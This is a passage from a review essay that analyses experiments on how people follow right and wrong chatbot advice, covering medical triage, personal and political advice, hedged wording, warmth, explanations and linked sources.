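However, a person can reject right advice and follow wrong advice in the same decision when a reply lists several conditions. For example, a model might suggest both migraine and bleeding around the brain, and the person might write down migraine when bleeding is the relevant condition. About two thirds of the models' suggestions were not on the list of relevant conditions, so this may have happened often. I think it is fairest to say that participants were poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

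The split is harder to estimate for the level of care, because the results don't include how often the models recommended the right level in conversation. In one pair of transcripts, two people described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who followed the second advice could die, and neither user had any obvious way of knowing that a small change in wording would have reversed the advice.

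Bean and colleagues also tested whether simulated patients or medical exam questions could have predicted these results. In 300 conversations with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to the participants' scores. Exam questions were no better as a guide. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while people using that model scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

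The trial was not fully realistic. Participants weren't ill or frightened, and they worked from a paragraph of text, whereas somebody with a real headache can describe it from experience. The models tested date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but think it unclear whether people using them would do better too.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises people on how urgently to seek care, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested its recommendations on written cases. According to *CARE-Bench*, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. These error rates are for the tool alone and don't measure harm to users.

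*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The researchers offered the study to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health app. Clinicians judged the agents' conversations more comprehensive than the plain chatbot's and about as safe, and people who used the agents more often felt prepared. These outcomes don't show whether anyone believed something false.

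### Advice on personal problems

Personal problems seldom have an agreed right answer, so a trial of personal advice has to measure something other than accuracy.

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which 2,302 UK residents each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Before the conversation, participants chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions that led them to one problem of their own. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them returned and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

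The trial randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. Eight covered every combination of three settings in the chatbot's instructions: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific and practical advice, and whether they included personal information about the user. In the ninth, the control condition, people talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest.

In the eight advice conditions, 75.6% of participants said at follow-up that they had followed the advice. Of the three settings, only personal information made a clear difference, raising the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The paper also reports rates of 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three are below the overall rate, so they can't cover exactly the same participants.

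The researchers tried to keep harmful advice away from participants, so the trial did not test whether people follow wrong advice. Another AI model screened every reply before the participant saw it, and the chatbot had to replace any reply flagged as harmful. When the researchers later read the flagged replies, they judged that 0.09% of everything the chatbot had written was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one such reply.

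That count includes only the replies the filter flagged. The professionals whose ratings were used to train it often disagreed about how harmful a reply was, although Luettgau and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters. Advice can also be wrong without being harmful in this sense, for instance if it leads someone to pursue a job that won't suit them. The trial therefore measured how willing people were to follow advice that was mostly harmless and of unknown quality.

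### What people report and what they do

The 75.6% looks less impressive beside the result for the control group, who had only talked about hobbies: 59.5% of them also said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

They may well have been telling the truth. GPT-4o made suggestions in those conversations too, about 0.4 per exchange, and someone who discussed gardening could easily have bought a plant that it mentioned. But it is easy to answer "yes", because a 20-minute conversation can contain many suggestions, and a person who acted on one of them may count that as following the advice. People also tend to ask about things they are already considering, so someone who asks how to get more exercise may have been about to start running anyway. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have misremembered, or given the answer that made them look good.

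The share of people who reported following the chatbot's advice was 75.6% after discussing a personal problem and 59.5% after discussing a hobby. The chatbot also gave more advice per message about personal problems. Neither the 75.6% nor the 16-point difference measures how many people changed their behaviour because of the chatbot. To measure that, researchers would need a comparison group with the same kinds of problem and no chatbot, and would have to ask both groups about the same actions, such as booking a medical appointment or applying for a job.

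Bean and colleagues avoided this difficulty by checking whether the conditions the model named in the transcripts appeared in people's final answers. This measure didn't depend on what participants remembered or were willing to admit. It showed that people took up relevant suggestions at most about half the time, whereas three quarters of participants in the personal-advice trial said they had followed the advice.

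These figures are compatible, since acting on any part of a long conversation is much easier than picking out one correct diagnosis. They show how much the result depends on the measure. Observed answers record what people did more reliably than self-reports, but answering a question about an invented illness has none of the consequences of quitting a job. Self-reports may be the only practical way to study decisions like that, and then the control group's figure matters as much as the main one.

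### Serious problems and well-being

Luettgau and colleagues examined whether people are more careful about following advice when more depends on the outcome. They measured the seriousness of each problem by combining the participant's own rating with an AI model's rating of the conversation. Participants reported following advice most often for problems of medium seriousness and least often for the most serious ones, where 62% still reported following it.

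The researchers also had an AI model rate the most important piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60% of the people who got high-stakes advice said they had followed it, and the rate didn't clearly fall as the stakes rose. They conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences, and that safety should therefore depend on the developer rather than the user's discretion.

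I don't think the evidence is strong enough to show that people rely too much on a chatbot when the stakes are high. The estimated effect of higher stakes on following advice was slightly negative, with a 95% interval that only just included zero (−0.17 to 0.01 on the model's scale), so people may have been a little more careful. The study also didn't randomize who had a serious problem or who got high-stakes advice. Following advice can also be the careful choice, such as when a chatbot tells someone with a worrying symptom to see a doctor. In half of the advice conditions, the chatbot was instructed to refer people to an expert whenever it lacked the expertise to help. To show overreliance, researchers would need to know which advice was bad and whether people had checked it.

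The effect on well-being was easier to measure because it didn't depend on participants' accounts of what they did with the advice. Participants filled in questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and similar matters before the conversation, straight after it and at follow-up. Those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In every condition, about 6 to 8% of people had moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety, or had clearly worse symptoms than before.

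People who said they had followed the advice reported better well-being at follow-up than people who said they hadn't. This doesn't show that the advice worked, because the same pattern was if anything stronger among the controls, whose advice was about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better a few weeks later.

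Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how these people would have fared without a conversation. The lack of a lasting benefit also doesn't mean that following the advice was a mistake. Most people had one short conversation about an ordinary problem, and even good advice from a friend might not change someone's answers to a mood questionnaire three weeks later.

### Political questions and the meaning of "no difference"

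Political facts are easier to score than personal advice. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people just after the July 2024 UK general election. They estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their vote. They then ran a series of trials to test whether this was likely to misinform people.

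In the main experiment, 1,147 UK residents rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, half of them true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four issues, chosen at random, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine, and rated the statements again. The two issues that a person hadn't researched served as a baseline, because ratings can shift a little just from answering twice.

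Participants' beliefs became slightly more accurate after research in both groups. On the seven-point scale, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points with a chatbot and 0.08 with search, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10 points, respectively. Chatbot users averaged 17.9 minutes on the two research tasks, slightly less than the 19.8 minutes for search users.

The main analysis combines these changes and compares them with those on issues that people didn't research. On its statistical scale, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. The difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues take this to mean that chatbots inform people as much as search does.

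A small estimate alone doesn't establish that chatbots and search are equally effective. The researchers had decided in advance that any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be too small to matter, so the whole interval would have to fit inside that range to show equivalence. The interval extends past both ends of the range. The paper treats this as support for equivalence, but the question is still open. Taken at face value, the result is compatible with chatbots being about a third less effective than search (0.09 out of 0.26) or about 50% more effective (0.13 out of 0.26).

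The interval rules out large effects. If chatbots had spread enough misinformation to cancel the benefit of doing any research, the difference would have been around −0.26, far outside the interval. This is useful evidence against the fear that asking a chatbot about politics would leave the average voter more misinformed than looking things up, at least for these models and these four issues.

A separate experiment with 1,711 people compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions instructed either to support the user's existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side. These instructions made no clear difference to belief in true and false statements (0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). Here too, the interval extends beyond the range the researchers had called negligible.

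Even a much larger trial that found a precise average effect of zero wouldn't show that people resist a chatbot's false claims, because the chatbots may have made very few. The trial measured what people believed at the end, not how often a chatbot misstated a fact or how often the person then accepted it. The average effect could also be zero if a few people were badly misled while others learned a little more than they would have from a search engine. To find overreliance in such a trial, someone would have to identify the false claims in the conversations and check whether belief in those claims had risen.

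## Confidence, hedging and warmth in the chatbot's wording

A false claim in a chatbot's reply usually reads just like a true one. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five popular chatbots about health topics that attract misinformation, such as stem cells and nutrition. Two experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026). Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026) reports that the chatbots sounded confident throughout and gave few caveats.

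If the wording showed which answers were doubtful, people could check those and follow the rest. Several experiments therefore vary the confidence signal, which is anything in the output that indicates how sure the system is, such as a hedge, a percentage or an assured tone. Others vary how warm or chatty the reply sounds. Warmth doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, but it may still affect whether people follow it.

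### Calibration, and why it isn't enough

A chatbot's confidence signal is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

A calibrated confidence signal doesn't necessarily help users decide which answers to reject. If a chatbot gets 70% of questions right and adds "I'm 70% sure" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the signal is the same for right and wrong answers. To help users, the signal has to differ between the two.

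Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, to people who can't judge the answers for themselves. They follow 90% of the answers that it states plainly and 50% of those that begin with "I'm not sure, but". What the hedges achieve then depends on where they go:

| Answers with a hedge | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Discrimination (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
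| None | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| All | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Half of the right ones, half of the wrong ones | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 20% of the right ones, 80% of the wrong ones | 82% | 58% | 24 |

Hedging every answer cuts overreliance by 40 points, but it also makes people reject right answers 40 points more often, so they are no better at choosing which answers to follow. A researcher who measured only overreliance would call this a success. Only the hedges in the last row improve discrimination. A hedge reduces following by 40 points, and wrong answers carry one 60 points more often than right answers do, so the gain is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, or 24 points.

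The example assumes that people can't check the answers. In practice, a hedge may prompt someone to look the answer up, and they will then tend to keep it if it is right and drop it if it is wrong. So even randomly placed hedges could improve discrimination.

An experiment in which all of the advice is wrong can't show whether a change in the chatbot's wording helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. People who follow less of it may have become better at judging advice or just more suspicious of all advice.

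### What readers infer from the text

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off the probability it gives to each option. These probabilities carry some information about the model's reliability, but users don't normally see them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used the probability of the chosen option as the model's internal confidence and compared it with the confidence of people who read only the model's text.

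The main experiments had 301 participants. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. For 122 participants, the answers came with the models' default explanations.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

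| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers' confidence | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |

The models' internal probabilities were a fair guide to which answers were wrong, but readers got very little of that information from the explanations.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues picked them so that the models' internal confidence ranged evenly from low to high, which left the models right on only 50% to 55% of them. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too confident. This doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers, not on how high their ratings were overall.

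The other 179 participants saw reworded explanations. Each answer came in one of nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") with three lengths. Readers' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", for all three models.

People's confidence also rose with each increase in explanation length. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version had about nine words, enough to give the answer and state how sure the model was. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for this was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version, and the statistical evidence leaned towards no real difference.

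### Doubting an answer and finding a better one

Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings in which a participant happened to have seen matching wording, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In these ratings, readers' confidence was better calibrated than with the default explanations, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better. People who always saw matching wording might do better still, because they could learn that the hedges were informative.

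Matching the wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. In the other 18% of cases, the model had been right 39% of the time, so people rejected right advice in about 7% of all cases and wrong advice in about 11%. The models were right about half the time overall. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, people therefore followed about 86% of the right advice and 78% of the wrong advice, a difference of only about 8 points. These rates pool all the versions of the wording.

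The likely reason is that participants had no better source of answers. When they overrode the model, their own answers were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Recognizing that an answer is doubtful helps someone who can look it up, ask a doctor or leave the question open. The better wording made these participants' trust more accurate, but they still had to pick one of four options on subjects that most of them didn't know.

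### Hedges on answers that people can check

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. A control group of 104 saw plainly worded answers from an AI search engine. Another 92 saw the same answers, half of which opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A further 94 saw impersonal hedges on half of the answers, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The remaining 114 had no AI.

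The eight AI answers were lightly edited responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four were wrong. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

First-person hedges lowered two of the three trust ratings. Average confidence in the AI's answers fell from 3.95 out of 5 in the control group to 3.66, and willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91. Participants' belief that the system was competent and well-meaning hardly changed. Impersonal hedges had no clear effect on any of the three average ratings.

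People also agreed with the AI less often when it used first-person hedges (74.8% of cases, against 80.9% in the control group), and their answers were more accurate (72.8%, against 63.9%). With impersonal hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy was 67.9%, neither clearly different from the control group's. People without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%.

Kim and colleagues also analysed right and wrong AI answers separately, though they had not planned this in advance. Because each question had only two options, their accuracy figures convert directly into follow rates:

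| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Discrimination (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control group, no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

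Both kinds of hedge made people less likely to follow wrong advice, and reduced their following of right advice by less. The gap between the two reductions was small, at 5.4 points for first-person hedges and 3.5 for impersonal ones, and chance could have produced differences of that size. Overreliance also remained common. People followed wrong advice with a first-person hedge 48.0% of the time, while people without AI gave the same wrong answers 35.3% of the time.

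Because the hedges were placed at random, any real improvement must come from what people did after reading them. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. This fits the idea that a hedge can work as a reminder to check.

The first-person group also followed fewer wrong answers than the control group when there was no hedge (56.4% against 67.0%). Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful throughout. The two groups may also have differed by chance, since each had only about 100 people and four questions with wrong advice.

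Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is thin. Only the first-person hedges differed clearly from the control group on agreement and accuracy, but the two kinds of hedge didn't differ clearly from each other on either measure. Agreement dropped more between plain and hedged answers in the impersonal group (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than in the first-person group (from 79.5% to 73.4%). The clearest difference between the two kinds was in willingness to use the system, which only the first-person hedges reduced.

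Another weakness is that the same four questions always came with wrong advice, and they were harder than the other four. People without AI got 64.7% of them right, compared with 77.9% of the others. Part of the difference between the two follow rates in each row is therefore due to the questions themselves. This doesn't bias the comparison of hedged and plain answers, because hedges were assigned at random.

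### Words, percentages and colours

Small changes in phrasing can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer in 4% of cases when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 88% for "I'm sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All of these percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. With so few judgments, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, though the much larger difference between "not sure" and "certain" is very unlikely to be.

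These figures measure how people respond to a phrase, not whether they follow more right advice than wrong. The response also depends on the setting. Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with 73.4% of the answers that opened with a first-person hedge, perhaps because the hedge came before a detailed answer with links to sources.

A percentage is less vague than "pretty sure", but Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misread numerical expressions of uncertainty. A chatbot also generates the percentage as text, like the rest of its reply. According to Steyvers and colleagues, when a model is asked for its confidence, the answer tends to be less accurate than the confidence researchers read from its internal probabilities. A reply of "95% sure" may therefore look more precise than it is.

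Microsoft's design guidance presents first-person hedges as a way to reduce overreliance and cites the experiment by Kim and colleagues. One of its examples, "I am 60% confident that", includes a number, but Kim and colleagues tested only hedges without numbers, so their results don't show how people would respond to it. The guidance does warn that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

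Some older experiments that showed an AI's confidence through numbers, words or colours are more encouraging. Kim and colleagues describe one by Bansal and colleagues in which displaying the AI's confidence as a number made people better at judging the sentiment of texts and answering questions. In another, Radensky and colleagues used words and colours to show how confident a music recommendation chatbot was, and varied how well calibrated those signals were. Well-calibrated signals raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance, although people could still reject good recommendations.

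Varying the calibration directly tests whether accurate signals help, which random hedges can't do. But a music recommendation is partly a matter of taste. These experiments also used different tasks and AI systems, so comparing their results can't show whether words, numbers or colours work best. To find out, researchers would have to show everyone the same right and wrong answers, with the same underlying confidence, and randomly assign the format each person sees.

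### A warm or conversational tone

A chatbot can sound just as friendly when it is wrong as when it is right. Judging by the invented example, if a friendly tone changes how often people follow advice, it should do so for both right and wrong advice.

The 199-person experiment by Yazan and colleagues can test this because it randomized both the chatbot's warmth and the correctness of its answers. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", included emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral version seemed fairly warm.

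The odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one. At that ratio, someone who would agree with the neutral chatbot's wrong answers half the time would agree with the warm chatbot's about 67% of the time, though anything from about 52% to 80% would fit the data.

Yazan and colleagues emphasize this effect on wrong answers and conclude that warmth contributes to overreliance. However, the estimated effect on right answers was almost the same, with the odds of following them about 1.9 times as high. The effect on wrong answers was statistically significant (p = 0.030) and the effect on right answers just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.057), but this is not evidence that the two effects differ. The results are consistent with warmth making people follow the chatbot more in general, with little or no change in how well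 they told right answers from wrong ones. In ordinary use, where most answers are right, a warm tone could therefore make people accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

The chatbot's warm tone didn't clearly reduce people's accuracy when its advice was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The warm tone also had no clear effect on whether people checked other websites.

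These estimates are harder to interpret because the analysis adjusts for ratings that participants gave after seeing the advice, such as how difficult they thought the question was for the chatbot. If a warm tone makes the chatbot seem more capable, the adjustment removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The experiment also can't show much about trust as an outcome, because Yazan and colleagues asked about trust in chatbots at the end but treated it as a trait participants had before the experiment.

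In a larger experiment on conversational tone, reported in *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave 477 participants an AI assistant that spread misinformation and randomly varied how conversational it was. The main outcome was trust. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper account, describes the set-up. The assistant, called Aida, gave health advice from a fixed script that contained false claims. The conversational version, unlike the other, greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter. One false claim, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help*, was that ginger could work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

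Liao and Sundar found that the conversational style raised trust by weakening the idea that machines are mechanical and incapable of judgment. The style didn't make people think Aida was more accurate or objective. The experiment assigned the style at random but didn't directly manipulate people's beliefs about machines, so this explanation for the higher trust is less secure. People who found Aida less mechanical may have trusted it more for other reasons.

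The experiment also varied whether participants could verify the information. Some had no such option, some saw a verification button that didn't work, some had to verify, and some could choose. Merely seeing the button made little difference to trust, but using it lowered the perceived credibility of the information. Of the 122 participants who could choose, the 61 who used the button may have been more sceptical from the start, so the group that had to verify gives a fairer comparison.

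Lower credibility ratings were the right response because the claims were false, but they don't show how many people would have acted on the advice. Participants also had no accurate version of Aida to judge, so the experiment can't show whether conversational wording makes people trust true claims more too, or whether verifying helps them tell true claims from false ones. An experiment with both true and false claims could test both, especially if participants also had to choose what to do.

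## Explanations, sources and the chance to check

A person can check a chatbot's answer only by comparing it with something else. Chatbots often provide an explanation that can be used for this, and some also link to sources. Here, "explanation" means the supporting details given with an answer, whether or not they describe how the model produced it.

One prediction is that explanations expose bad answers, because a wrong answer needs a faulty argument and readers can spot the fault. People would then follow less wrong advice and at least as much right advice. The opposing prediction is that explanations make every answer more convincing, because people take the presence of reasons as a sign of quality without examining them. People would then follow more advice, both right and wrong.

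Most of the earlier evidence favours the second prediction. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe experiments in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect AI predictions, even when humans wrote the explanations. They attribute this to the tasks researchers had chosen.

### When checking is worth the effort

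Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against what they stand to gain by checking. In their account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

When an AI answers a question about a long passage, a written explanation saves the reader almost no work, because checking the reasons requires reading the passage, and anyone who has read it could answer the question without the AI. An explanation saves much more work with a large maze. Finding the way out takes a long time, but if the AI draws its route on the maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it goes through a wall.

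Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. A check that catches every error is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 cents on average, ignoring the work of finding the right answer afterwards, so people should check if the effort feels like less than that. An explanation that lowers the effort of checking from 5 cents to 1 cent will lead them to start checking. Lowering it from 5 cents to 4 won't change what they do, because the effort is still more than the check is worth, and neither will lowering it from 1.5 cents to 1, because they were already checking. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, a check is worth 0.2 cents, so even a good explanation may go unread.

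In the five experiments, 731 participants had to pick the right one of four exits from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted route. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route crossed a wall.

In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes. With the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), people who saw the route followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw only the suggestion. With the smallest (10 by 10), which people could easily solve alone, the route made no clear difference. Both results fit the account. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction for medium mazes (25 by 25), and they didn't find one. Perhaps a medium maze was still easy enough that the route saved little work, but the account gives no way to tell in advance how hard a task must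 be for the route to help.

The later experiments supported the account. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they took less effort to understand, and people relied less on wrong suggestions when right answers paid more. The bonus in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, however, had no clear effect.

These mazes were a favourable case for explanations because every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault. A chatbot, however, can support a wrong answer with a fluent paragraph that contains no fault a layperson would notice.

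### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied explanations of this kind in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They began with a small study in which 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13. Participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of the cases where it was right and 9 of those where it was wrong.

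Participants said they judged replies by their explanations, by their sources and by whether ChatGPT contradicted itself. One said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on the answer. The study had so few participants that it could only suggest hypotheses for later studies to test.

The preregistered experiment that followed had 308 participants. Each answered eight difficult two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one reply from an invented chatbot called Theta. Four of Theta's answers were right and four were wrong. Within each set of four, one reply gave only the answer, one added an explanation, one added three links to sources, and one added both. The researchers randomized which question got which kind of reply. They got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was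 correct, even when it was wrong.

| Theta's reply | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Discrimination (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The negative numbers mean that people followed wrong advice more often than right advice. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. The differences between the rows are more informative than the numbers themselves.

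Explanations made people follow both right and wrong advice more often. Without sources, the increase was larger for right advice (11.0 points, against 4.6 for wrong advice), but with sources it was larger for wrong advice (8.7 points, against 6.5 for right advice). The analysis found no clear difference between the effects on right and wrong advice, so explanations seem mainly to have made people follow Theta more, rather than helping them tell right advice from wrong.

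Participants' ratings also suggest that they couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. When Theta gave an explanation but no sources, they rated how well it had justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations for wrong answers raised participants' confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. Those explanations also made participants less likely to write down a question they would like to ask Theta next. They did so for 65.3% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 27.6% of those with one.

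### Sources and who opens them

Sources had a different effect. When answers came without an explanation, adding links made participants 6.2 points more likely to follow right advice and 10.0 points less likely to follow wrong advice. The change for right advice could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes is much less likely to be. Participants also spent longer on wrong answers with links (1.39 minutes) than on those without (0.89), and 45 of them wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source.

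The links in this experiment were unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that they were all real, relevant and mostly accurate. A participant who opened one had a fair chance of finding out if Theta was wrong.

Most participants (189 of 308) opened no links, and 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong and had given links, people who opened one got the right answer 37.0% of the time and gave Theta's answer the other 63%. People who opened none were right 24.2% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or already suspicious, so the difference between the two groups doesn't measure the benefit of checking. The experiment did randomize whether a reply had links, so its estimate of the effect of offering them is more reliable.

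Links and explanations may also work against each other. People followed wrong advice least often when it came with links but no explanation. They opened links in about 24% of cases when there was an explanation and 28% when there wasn't, though that difference could be due to chance.

Leaving out explanations would still be a poor policy for a chatbot that is usually right. Adding an explanation to sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 when Theta was wrong. If those figures held at other levels of chatbot accuracy, adding the explanation would help overall whenever the chatbot was right more than 57% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, users would get about 74% of these questions right with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. The figures may not hold, because people who rarely catch a chatbot in an error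 might stop opening its links.

Each participant saw one fixed reply per question, so the experiment can't show whether a full conversation is more persuasive than a bare answer.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half.

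Participants followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This fits the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, since comparing two numbers in the same paragraph takes far less effort than researching the population of a continent. It also supports the prediction that people can recognize a wrong answer from a faulty argument, as long as the fault is easy to notice.

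But the contradictions arose by accident on three particular questions, and people might have found those wrong answers less believable anyway. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to write a consistent and a contradictory explanation for the same wrong answer and randomize which one each person saw. With the contradictory explanations, people still followed about as much wrong advice as they did without any explanation (73.2%), so the contradictions seem to have done little more than remove the extra persuasion that an explanation provides.

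Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This might help with such errors, but it would not help when a wrong answer comes with a consistent explanation, as nine of Theta's 12 wrong answers did.

### Splitting the advice into its parts

Some AI systems combine several kinds of data, such as photographs and text, to reach a single conclusion. Showing what the system concluded from each kind might help people notice when the overall conclusion is unreliable. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a preregistered experiment on used-car prices. The advice appeared on a screen without any conversation, but the question of how extra detail affects users also applies to conversational AI.

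The 240 participants each judged whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had produced an overall verdict on each car, along with one verdict from the photographs alone and another from the written specifications alone. The overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars. One group saw only the overall verdict, a second saw all three verdicts, a third saw the overall verdict with an explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts with an explanation for each.

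| What participants saw | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Discrimination (percentage points) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| All three verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by 5.1 points between the top and bottom rows, but participants became only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed right advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). The rate of following advice rose by 9.6 points when the advice was right and 8.4 points when it was wrong, so the gap between the two grew by only 1.2 points.

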